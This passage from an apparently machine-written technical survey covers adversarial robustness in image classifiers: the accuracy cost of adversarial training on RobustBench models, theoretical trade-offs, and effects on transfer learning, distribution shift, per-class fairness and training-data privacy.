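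They also give a small mathematical model of such a shortcut. In each input, the first number, x₁, is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true class. The second number, x₂, is +1 or −1. In the world at large it is almost unrelated to the class, but in the tidied data its sign nearly always matches the class. A classifier that uses only x₂ is therefore highly accurate on the tidied data, and it stays so when an attacker can change every number by up to 0.99, because that cannot change the sign of x₂. But changing x₁ by just over 0.5 can reverse its sign, and with it the true class. Within the same 0.99 limit, the attacker can therefore make the classifier wrong on every input it originally got right, and the usual measure of robust accuracy would still be close to 100% because it keeps the old labels.

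This also limits a more optimistic result. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured l∞ distances in four image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Apart from a few noisy examples, pictures of different classes were more than twice the usual attack radius apart, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and stable on them. But the paper measured distances only between pictures in the collections, and altering a picture can change its true class at a much shorter distance.

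### Smaller radii and photographs

The digit experiment used an unusually large radius on unusually simple pictures. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task with strong robustness results at such radii. The usual l∞ radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is about a thirteenth of 0.4. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes changes of that size as imperceptible, so they don't alter the true label. At 16/255 some pictures begin to look like another class, and at 32/255 many look like another class.

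Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks can also change what people see in CIFAR-10 pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they report that AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures at 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and on their answers 727 no longer fitted the original label. Some of these showed nothing recognisable. In 39% of them, or roughly 280 pictures, most of the human labellers chose the same "wrong" class as the network. A network with certificates for the originals of those pictures at 8/255 would have to give the altered versions the original label, which most of these labellers rejected. That would affect about 3% of the test set, far less than among the digits. The study had only three human labellers, all from the team, and did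 not test a certified network.

For full-size photographs, the l2 radii in use look safer. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an adversarially trained network to design alterations to ImageNet photographs and showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second. With an l2 change of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original class. Alterations of the same size designed with a standard network had very little effect on people. A change of 30 is ten times the largest radius in the ImageNet smoothing results described earlier, so those certificates are unlikely to cover many true changes of class. Small objects are a possible exception, since a small change may be enough to cover one up.

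### Attempts at a remedy

Tramèr and colleagues tried rotating and shifting the training digits as well as attacking them. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed part of the original finding with their own network. On the handmade digits from 2020, adversarial training reduced the network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%, while its accuracy under ordinary attacks rose from 0% to 88.9%. They then trained a network on both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples, using labels from ten people for the invariance-based ones. It reached 71.0% agreement and 79.0% accuracy under attack, below the better earlier result on each measure but above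 the worse one.

For large changes to colour pictures, Addepalli and colleagues replace the original label in training with a blend of the network's answers for the original picture and for a more heavily altered one, which may already look like something else. They report better results than earlier defences for changes of up to 8/255 and up to 16/255. Bartoldson and colleagues would change the test instead. When they removed the pictures that attacks could make invalid, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

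None of these remedies comes with a proof, and no known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the certified-classifier experiment. The closest recent work, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), generated different pictures that produce the same response in parts of a network, and asked people to classify them. People did not always see these pictures as equivalent, even when the network had been trained to be robust.

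## What 186 robust image classifiers lose in accuracy

Image classifiers trained to resist attacks usually get fewer ordinary pictures right than undefended ones. Papers on defences seldom show how many fewer, because most compare a new defended classifier only with earlier defended ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares undefended classifiers with 186 defended ones from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests classifiers with AutoAttack.

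RobustBench keeps a separate list for each combination of picture set, distance and radius. Each entry gives the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its architecture (the layout and size of the network). Entries don't give the accuracy of a standard model, so a reader who sees a clean accuracy of 84% cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Bunzel argues that a company might accept a loss of two points as insurance but find a model unusable after losing ten.

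### Adversarial training

All 186 models depend on adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average error on the training pictures. Adversarial training reduces the average error on the worst altered version of each picture:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here E is the average over the training pictures x and their labels y, J measures the error, and δ is a change no larger than the radius ε. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with an attack, typically projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps. After attacking a batch of pictures, the program adjusts the parameters so that the network gives the altered pictures their original labels. This changes the network, so the program has to attack again for the next batch. Zhang,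 Xing and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that this typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

The altered pictures are extra training examples, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that they improved accuracy on ordinary pictures when training pictures were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. With more training pictures the advantage shrank, and beyond some point the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard ones.

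### The gap to standard models

Bunzel measures the loss as the difference in clean accuracy between a defended model and a standard one. The size of the loss depends on which standard model is used. Comparing against the most accurate standard model on record shows how much accuracy a buyer gives up by choosing a defended model. Using the most accurate one published by the year the defended model came out accounts for general progress in the field. Using a standard network with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of the defended model's training.

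The table gives the average loss in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. "Exact matches" leaves out the models for which Bunzel had to use the score of a related architecture.

| List | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Loss against best on record | Loss against best of same year | Loss against same architecture | Exact matches only |
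|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 29.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

The average loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best standard model and from 3.5 to 17.5 points against a standard model with a matched architecture. Adjusting for the year makes almost no difference, because the record scores were set by 2020 for the two CIFAR datasets and by 2022 for ImageNet.

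These averages include early and weak defences. The most robust model on the l∞ list for CIFAR-10 gets 93.6% of ordinary pictures right and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is a very large network modified after training with a method called MeanSparse. Its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below the record of 99.5%, which means it misclassifies almost thirteen times as many ordinary pictures as the record holder (6.4% compared with 0.5%).

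Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If the standard model gets every attacked picture wrong, the defended model gives more correct answers overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a mistake that an attacker has planned may do much more harm than an accidental one. Still, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* points out that a self-driving car will mostly meet ordinary street signs, and that designers may decide to do without robustness if it reduces accuracy.

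MeanSparse models also lead the other three lists:

| List | Clean accuracy of the leader | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so these leaders may not represent the best defences of 2026.

Within the ranking, the more robust models tend to be more accurate too. The ten most robust models on the l∞ list for CIFAR-10 have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, about six points above the average for the whole list, and the top ten on each of the other lists also beat that list's average. Better methods and larger networks can improve both robustness and accuracy. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of defended models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in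 2024. However, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 leading ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack.

### How far to trust the figures

Bunzel collected the standard models' scores from papers, leaderboards and software libraries instead of testing all the models in the same way. For 94 of the 186 models, no one had published a standard score for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used the score of a related architecture. Two more models have no match. When only exact matches count, the loss is smaller on CIFAR-100 but slightly larger on both CIFAR-10 lists, although the paper's abstract describes it as narrower.

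The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points looks wrong. Bunzel lists the leading CIFAR-100 model at 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched standard network. That implies a standard score of 95.34%, exactly the score Bunzel uses for the same architecture on CIFAR-10. A similar standard network in the comparison reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If a CIFAR-10 score was mistakenly used in the CIFAR-100 calculation, the average of 17.5 points is too high, and the 14.0 points from ten exact matches is the safer estimate.

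Some figure captions also contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any defended CIFAR-10 model, although the average is 87.49%. Another gives a range of 79% to 95% for CIFAR-100, where the average is 66.61%. The paper's conclusion calls the gap "universally negative", but a few models do better than their matched standard networks, by at most 0.4 points.

Even comparing models with exactly the same architecture does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. About a quarter of the defended models on the l∞ list for CIFAR-10 were trained with additional data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel compares the defended models with standard networks trained by the original recipes, although improved versions exist. This may also make the loss look smaller.

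Experiments in which one team trains the same network with and without adversarial training avoid most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 and got a clean accuracy of 95.29% with standard training. TRADES, their version of adversarial training, lowered this by more than ten points, to 84.92%, but raised accuracy under a 20-step attack to 56.61%. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 10.3 points, but the loss was only 3.1 points on a selection of ImageNet classes at a small radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, clean accuracy was 99.20% with standard training and 99.31% with adversarial training.

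In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) still call the trade-off between accuracy and robustness persistent. They adversarially trained a transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 85.04% on clean images and 43.60% under a 20-step attack.

### Data that force a choice

The claim that robustness trades off against accuracy can mean three things. The first is that defended networks have been less accurate so far, which the experiments above establish for CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. The second is that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, which a single constructed example is enough to prove. The third, much stronger claim is that no classifier can be both on the photographs in these benchmarks. Neither a constructed example nor a long record of failed attempts can prove this.

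Zhang and colleagues start from an equation:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed alteration to change its answer. In the earlier example of 100 test images, ten were natural errors and attacks exposed at least 30 boundary errors, so the robust error was at least 40%. The equation holds for every classifier and does not imply that reducing one kind of error must increase the other.

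Zhang and colleagues use a simple example to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker who can move a number by ε can always push it into a neighbouring stripe, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half of the time, with or without an attack. The example is valid but artificial, because the attack also moves the number to where the other class is correct. Keeping the original answer there would be an invariance error, like those Tramèr and colleagues found in handwritten digits.

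TRADES lets engineers choose how much weight to give to each kind of error. It minimises

J(f(x), y) + max over x′ of J(f(x), f(x′)) / λ

The first term penalises wrong answers on ordinary pictures. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs for a picture and for its worst altered version x′, whether or not the answer is correct. A smaller λ makes stability more important. Zhang and colleagues varied this weight for one network on CIFAR-10:

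| Weight on stability (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increase in weight raised robustness by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. The next raised robustness by only six points and lowered clean accuracy by about five. On MNIST, moving from the lowest weight to the highest lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point.

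Tsipras and colleagues invented a less artificial example, in which an accurate classifier has to combine many weak features. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d weak features is a random number with a mean of η in class +1 and −η in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1 in both.

With 10,000 weak features and an η of 0.03, the sign of any one weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is far more accurate than one that uses the strong feature. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The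 same shift cannot reverse the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict applies to every classifier. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

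The limit can be derived by counting 100 typical inputs. In five of them, the strong feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only one mistake in the 100, so it gets at least four of those five right by following the weak features instead of the strong one. If an attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95, those inputs look just like the five, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, but they now indicate the wrong class, so it gets at most a fifth of the 95 right, which is 19.

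A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Compared with a 99% accurate classifier, it loses four points of clean accuracy and gains at least 76 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not improve this tradeoff, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the probabilities exactly.

### Patterns that people do not see

Photographs may contain weak clues of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature f as any rule that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

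E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the class. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the attacker has chosen the worst alteration for each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary pictures, but small alterations can make it evidence against the correct answer. Standard training doesn't discourage the use of such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

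Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain patterns that networks use but people don't notice. They made a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they would alter a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". They did this to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, and in one version they chose the new labels at random. To a person, the pictures still showed their original subjects. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures reached good accuracy on ordinary test pictures with correct labels. It could have learned to match pictures with labels only from the tiny alterations, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

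The researchers also tried to remove such patterns. They took an unrelated picture and changed it until it produced the same response as a chosen training picture in the last layer before the output of an adversarially trained network. The changed picture kept mainly the features that this robust network used. Standard training on a set of these pictures produced a network that was accurate and fairly robust, even though its training included no attacks. When the researchers repeated the procedure using a standard network's internal responses, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

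If this account is right, adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops a network from using patterns that help identify the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not rely on these patterns and seem to exploit blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. The experiments with altered training sets show that networks can reach good accuracy using fragile patterns, but not that a highly accurate classifier has to use them.

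### Whether photographs force the same choice

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart in l∞ distance, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. The paper describes a classifier that gives each picture the label of the nearest class. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart, any picture changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly.

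The proof requires the distance to each complete class, such as every possible picture of a cat, but the paper measured distances only to the pictures in the collections. It acknowledges this and argues that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since they hardly appear in the test sets. It also objects that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap because its random numbers have no upper or lower limit, whereas photographs of different classes seem to be well separated.

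But a sample from that example would look well separated too. If someone drew 60,000 inputs from the version with 10,000 weak features, practically every pair from opposite classes would differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the shift of 0.06 that the attacker needs. Even so, no classifier with 99% accuracy on new inputs could exceed 19% robust accuracy. Distances within a collection therefore cannot show that photographs are free of the conflict.

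The paper's training experiments are better evidence that current methods cause part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training pictures correctly under attack, but only 43.51% of the test pictures. Its clean accuracy fell from 99.84% on training pictures to 83.51% on test pictures, a much larger drop than the standard network's. The researchers also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and the best TRADES network with dropout was still about nine points less accurate than a standard one on clean pictures.

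Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found another avoidable loss of accuracy in ordinary adversarial training. They identified the CIFAR-10 training pictures that an attack could make the network misclassify with only a tenth of the usual radius. When they used weaker alterations for these pictures during training, the network's robustness hardly changed, and with a suitable setting its clean accuracy improved. Weaker alterations to the remaining pictures did reduce robustness.

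A 2026 proof addresses how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be robust when it can divide the inputs in any way. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares two ideal classifiers for data with two classes. One makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the other makes the fewest when an attacker can alter each input by up to ε. Within any bounded part of the input space, the regions that the two classifiers assign to each class lie at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the boundary of the more accurate classifier is smooth enough. The robust classifier therefore approaches the accurate one as ε shrinks.

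Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier conflicts among simple classifiers, and cite Nakkiran's suggestion that robustness conflicts with simplicity more than with accuracy. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the result as applying to linear ones. The two theorems are compatible because the new one assumes that the probability of each class varies continuously across the input space, while the strong feature in the older example takes only two values. The new theorem also limits how far a boundary moves, but it doesn't directly limit how many additional mistakes result, since a small movement can affect many inputs if they are crowded near the boundary.

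The theorem also gives little information about pictures at the radii in use. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, and multiplying that by 8/255 gives about 96, although two pictures can never be more than 1 apart in l∞ distance. The bound therefore excludes nothing unless the rest of the constant, which depends on the data, is below about 0.01. A version for limited training data requires the number of examples to grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 at this radius, that number has more than 6,900 digits, while the training set has 50,000 pictures. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures and may need far fewer examples, but the theorem assumes data spread throughout a region.

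Human vision shows that a classifier can be robust at human levels of accuracy, since changes of 8/255 rarely affect how people read a picture. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. It remains unknown whether any classifier could reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and stay close to that figure under attack.

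## How robust image classifiers do on transfer, distribution shift, fairness and privacy

Adversarial training changes how a network responds to every picture, so it can affect qualities that clean and robust accuracy don't measure. Researchers have tested how well adversarially trained classifiers adapt to new tasks, handle new photographs, treat different classes and protect their training data. These classifiers did better than standard ones in some tests and worse in others.

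### Adapting a classifier to a new task

Engineers who have too few pictures to train a classifier from scratch often use transfer learning, which means adapting a network already trained on ImageNet. In the fixed-feature version, they freeze the network, use the numbers in its last layer before the output to describe each picture, and train only a new final layer. In the full-network version, they train all the parameters, which takes more computation but usually gives higher accuracy.

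Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better, so robust networks might be expected to transfer worse. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found the opposite. They trained four sizes of network on ImageNet, with and without adversarial training, at l2 radii from 0.01 to 5. They then adapted the networks to 12 other picture collections and averaged the accuracy over ten runs. The table shows half of the 12 tasks:

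| New task | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, robust | Full-network, standard | Full-network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

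Averaged over all 12 tasks, the robust networks gained 5.2 points with fixed features but only about 0.8 points when training adjusted the whole network. The two CIFAR collections account for more than half of the 5.2-point gain. Robust networks were also better starting points for programs that locate and outline objects in a picture.

These figures use the best radius for each task. Salman and colleagues chose the radius with one set of runs and measured accuracy with another, so a few lucky runs don't explain the gains. But an engineer would have to repeat the search for each new task, because the best radius varied widely. It was 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most other tasks, so the best network was usually only slightly robust. Training ResNet-50, a common network, at a radius of 0.1 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 75.80% to 74.78%, while a radius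 of 3 lowered it to 62.83%. In a separate comparison at a fixed radius of 3, a robust DenseNet-161 did better than its standard counterpart on both CIFAR tasks but worse on the other five. On pets, for example, it reached 91.85%, compared with 94.55% for the standard network.

Salman and colleagues suggest that robustness and ImageNet accuracy both help transfer, but that adversarial training raises robustness while lowering accuracy. To test this, they adversarially trained six other architectures at the same radius of 3. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among these networks, compared with 79% among their standard versions.

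Salman and colleagues also suggest a reason for the different radii. A network trained to ignore changes up to some size may also ignore real differences of that size, which matters when classes differ only in fine detail. CIFAR images are tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block, so the differences between classes grow too. When they shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR size and enlarged them again, the other datasets responded to the radius much as the CIFAR ones did. They don't consider this conclusive, and they leave open why robust features transfer well at all. One hypothesis is that these features are closer to the ones people use.

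Salman and colleagues measured the accuracy of the adapted networks, not their robustness, so a network adapted from a robust one may still be easy to attack. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) tried to preserve robustness. According to Salman and colleagues, that earlier work found that standard ImageNet networks were more accurate on the new task than robust ones, which contradicts their own result.

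### New photographs

Natural distribution shifts are differences between a classifier's test set and the photographs it classifies in use, for example in lighting, setting or choice of objects. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 tests to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to unmodified new photographs. Designers had tried to make 86 of these models more robust, through adversarial training or other means.

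One of the tests used ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers repeated the procedure used to collect the original ImageNet test set. People classify both sets about equally well, but models do worse on the new one. A standard model's accuracy on the original set predicts its accuracy on the new set almost perfectly. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a defended model does better than this prediction:

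effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy expected of a standard model with the same clean accuracy

Suppose standard models with 70% clean accuracy typically get 58% of the new pictures right. A defended model with the same clean accuracy that gets 60% right has an effective robustness of two points. But if that network had 76% clean accuracy and got 64% of the new pictures right before the defence, the defence made it four points worse on them. Taori and colleagues call this change relative robustness, and argue that a useful defence should score above zero on both measures.

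Among the non-standard models, robustness to attacks had almost no relation to effective robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of −0.05. The correlation was slightly stronger, at 0.24, for robustness to artificial noise, blur and simulated weather. A defended model with no effective robustness does only as well on new photographs as a standard model with the same, lower clean accuracy, so the accuracy it lost in training also lowers its accuracy on new photographs. The attacks in these tests were small, with l∞ radii of at most 2/255 and l2 radii of at most 0.5.

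The benefit doesn't carry over, probably because the images within a small perturbation radius of a photograph of a chair are all near-copies of that photograph. A photograph of another chair in another room lies far outside that radius.

Results on video were a partial exception. Taori and colleagues scored each model on its worst answer among the 20 frames around a chosen frame. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, as do a picture and its adversarially altered version. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were less accurate on these tests than the undefended network, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

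One adversarially trained model, tested on paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, beat the prediction by 22.7 points and its undefended version by 5.7. Across all the natural shifts, only training on larger and more varied data helped repeatedly, though not in every case. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, but another, trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data, had no effective robustness.

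### Errors concentrated in a few classes

An average can hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training at an l∞ radius of 8/255. The adversarially trained network had 84.5% clean accuracy and 43.6% accuracy under a 20-step attack, but the results for individual classes varied widely:

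| Class | Clean accuracy, standard | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in each class, so a shortage of cat pictures doesn't explain the gap. The standard network's accuracy under attack was the same for every class, but only because it was always 0%. Xu and colleagues found similar differences between classes with another architecture, with photographs of house numbers and with l2 attacks. They also found them with randomized smoothing, so an average certified accuracy can also hide classes where accuracy is low.

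Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts the classes that were already difficult. Their figures support this in percentage points, since clean accuracy fell by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars. But the error rate rose by a similar factor for both, to about 3.1 times its original level for cats and 3.4 times for cars. The wider gap between classes could therefore partly reflect a general increase in errors, a possibility Xu and colleagues also raise.

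In one mathematical model, robust training favours the easier of two classes. The classes have bell-shaped distributions with different spreads, and a classifier separates them with a straight boundary. In a one-dimensional example, class A is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and class B on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. Class B is harder because more of its inputs fall towards class A's side.

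The boundary with the fewest ordinary errors lies at about −0.34. An attacker who can move each input by 1 in effect brings the two centres to −1 and +1, and the boundary with the fewest errors under attack then lies at about +0.24. Moving the boundary from the first position to the second changes the error rates as follows:

| | Boundary at −0.34 | Boundary at +0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, class A | 5% | 1% |
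| Ordinary errors, class B | 12% | 19% |
| Errors under attack, class A | 25% | 11% |
| Errors under attack, class B | 25% | 35% |

The average error under attack falls from about 25% to 23%, but only because class A improves more than class B worsens. Xu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the ordinary error always falls for class A and rises for class B. In the real networks, however, errors on unaltered pictures rose for every class. A second version of the model reproduces this by adding features that the classifier stops using under adversarial training, and the error still rises more for the harder class.

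Changes to training can reduce the gap between classes. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to errors in weak classes and used a larger perturbation radius for them. Accuracy under attack rose from 17.3% to 30.5% for the weakest class and from 43.6% to 47.3% on average, while average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports a significant improvement with a different training method. But *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) describes the fairness of adversarially trained models as unsatisfactory.

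"Fairness" here means fairness between classes of objects. Xu and colleagues warn that a robust face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less well than others, but they didn't test this.

### Who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, an outsider uses a model's answers to guess whether a particular picture was in its training set. This may disclose private information. For example, anyone whose scan helped train a hospital's model must have been a patient there.

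Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested such attacks on networks with six kinds of defence. The simplest attack guesses "member" if the network gives the correct label with a confidence above some threshold. Song and colleagues added a version that first alters the picture to mislead the network and then checks its confidence in the correct label. Half of the test pictures came from the training set, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the best result from either attack for standard networks and for networks trained against projected gradient descent:

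| Pictures | Correct guesses, standard | Correct guesses, robust | Robust network under attack, training pictures | Robust network under attack, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 68.83% | 99.00% | 77.63% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.12% | 64.49% | 96.91% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | 96.08% | 46.61% |

The last two columns help explain the leak. Adversarial training makes the network stable around its training pictures, but this stability carries over poorly to new ones. An outsider could alter each CIFAR-10 picture to try to fool the network, then guess "member" if the network still answers correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't. These guesses would be right for 96.08% of the training pictures and 53.39% of the new ones, or about 75% overall, which is almost as good as the best membership attack in the table. Song and colleagues add that adversarial training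 increases each training picture's influence on the finished network.

Three of the six defences train networks so that their robustness can be proved, and these networks also leaked more about their training data than the standard network did. Song and colleagues measure the outsider's advantage as twice the difference between the success rate and 50%. On the face pictures, the defences without proofs raised this advantage to as much as 3.2 times the standard network's, and the highest figure for all six was 4.5 times.

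Some defences weakened privacy much less. TRADES, which balances accuracy against stability, raised the attacker's share of correct guesses on Fashion-MNIST by less than two percentage points. The experiments also favour the attacker, who knows the training radius and uses the most successful threshold. But *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) points out that an average success rate can hide a greater risk to some people.

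### Reconstructing faces

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, July 2026) supports a link between robustness and privacy leaks, but for a different attack, model inversion, and with a different explanation. In model inversion, someone with full access to a face-recognition network tries to generate recognisable pictures of the people in its training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer measured how often a separate network matched these pictures to the right person.

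Researchers compared undefended networks with networks that had one of three privacy defences, meant to reduce the private information a network holds. For one large network, the best of these defences cut successful reconstructions from 88.2% to 19.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 91.1%. But the network's accuracy under AutoAttack at an l∞ radius of 0.0005 fell from 89.9% to 0%.

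Across 18 networks, a formula based on clean accuracy and accuracy at three very small radii explained about 93% of the variation in successful reconstructions. A fit this close is less impressive with so few networks and four predictors. One defence broke the pattern by reducing reconstructions from networks trained on one of the face collections while raising their accuracy at a radius of 0.0025. The link also did not hold for four other defences, which disrupt the attacker's search.

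To test cause and effect, Torp and colleagues trained ten networks and randomly assigned half to what they call anti-adversarial training. It rewards a network for classifying an adversarial example as the class that the alteration imitates, the opposite of adversarial training. The share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%, which shows that this training protects against the attack. Torp and colleagues attribute the protection to non-robust features, since an attacker cannot turn patterns that people don't see into a recognisable face.

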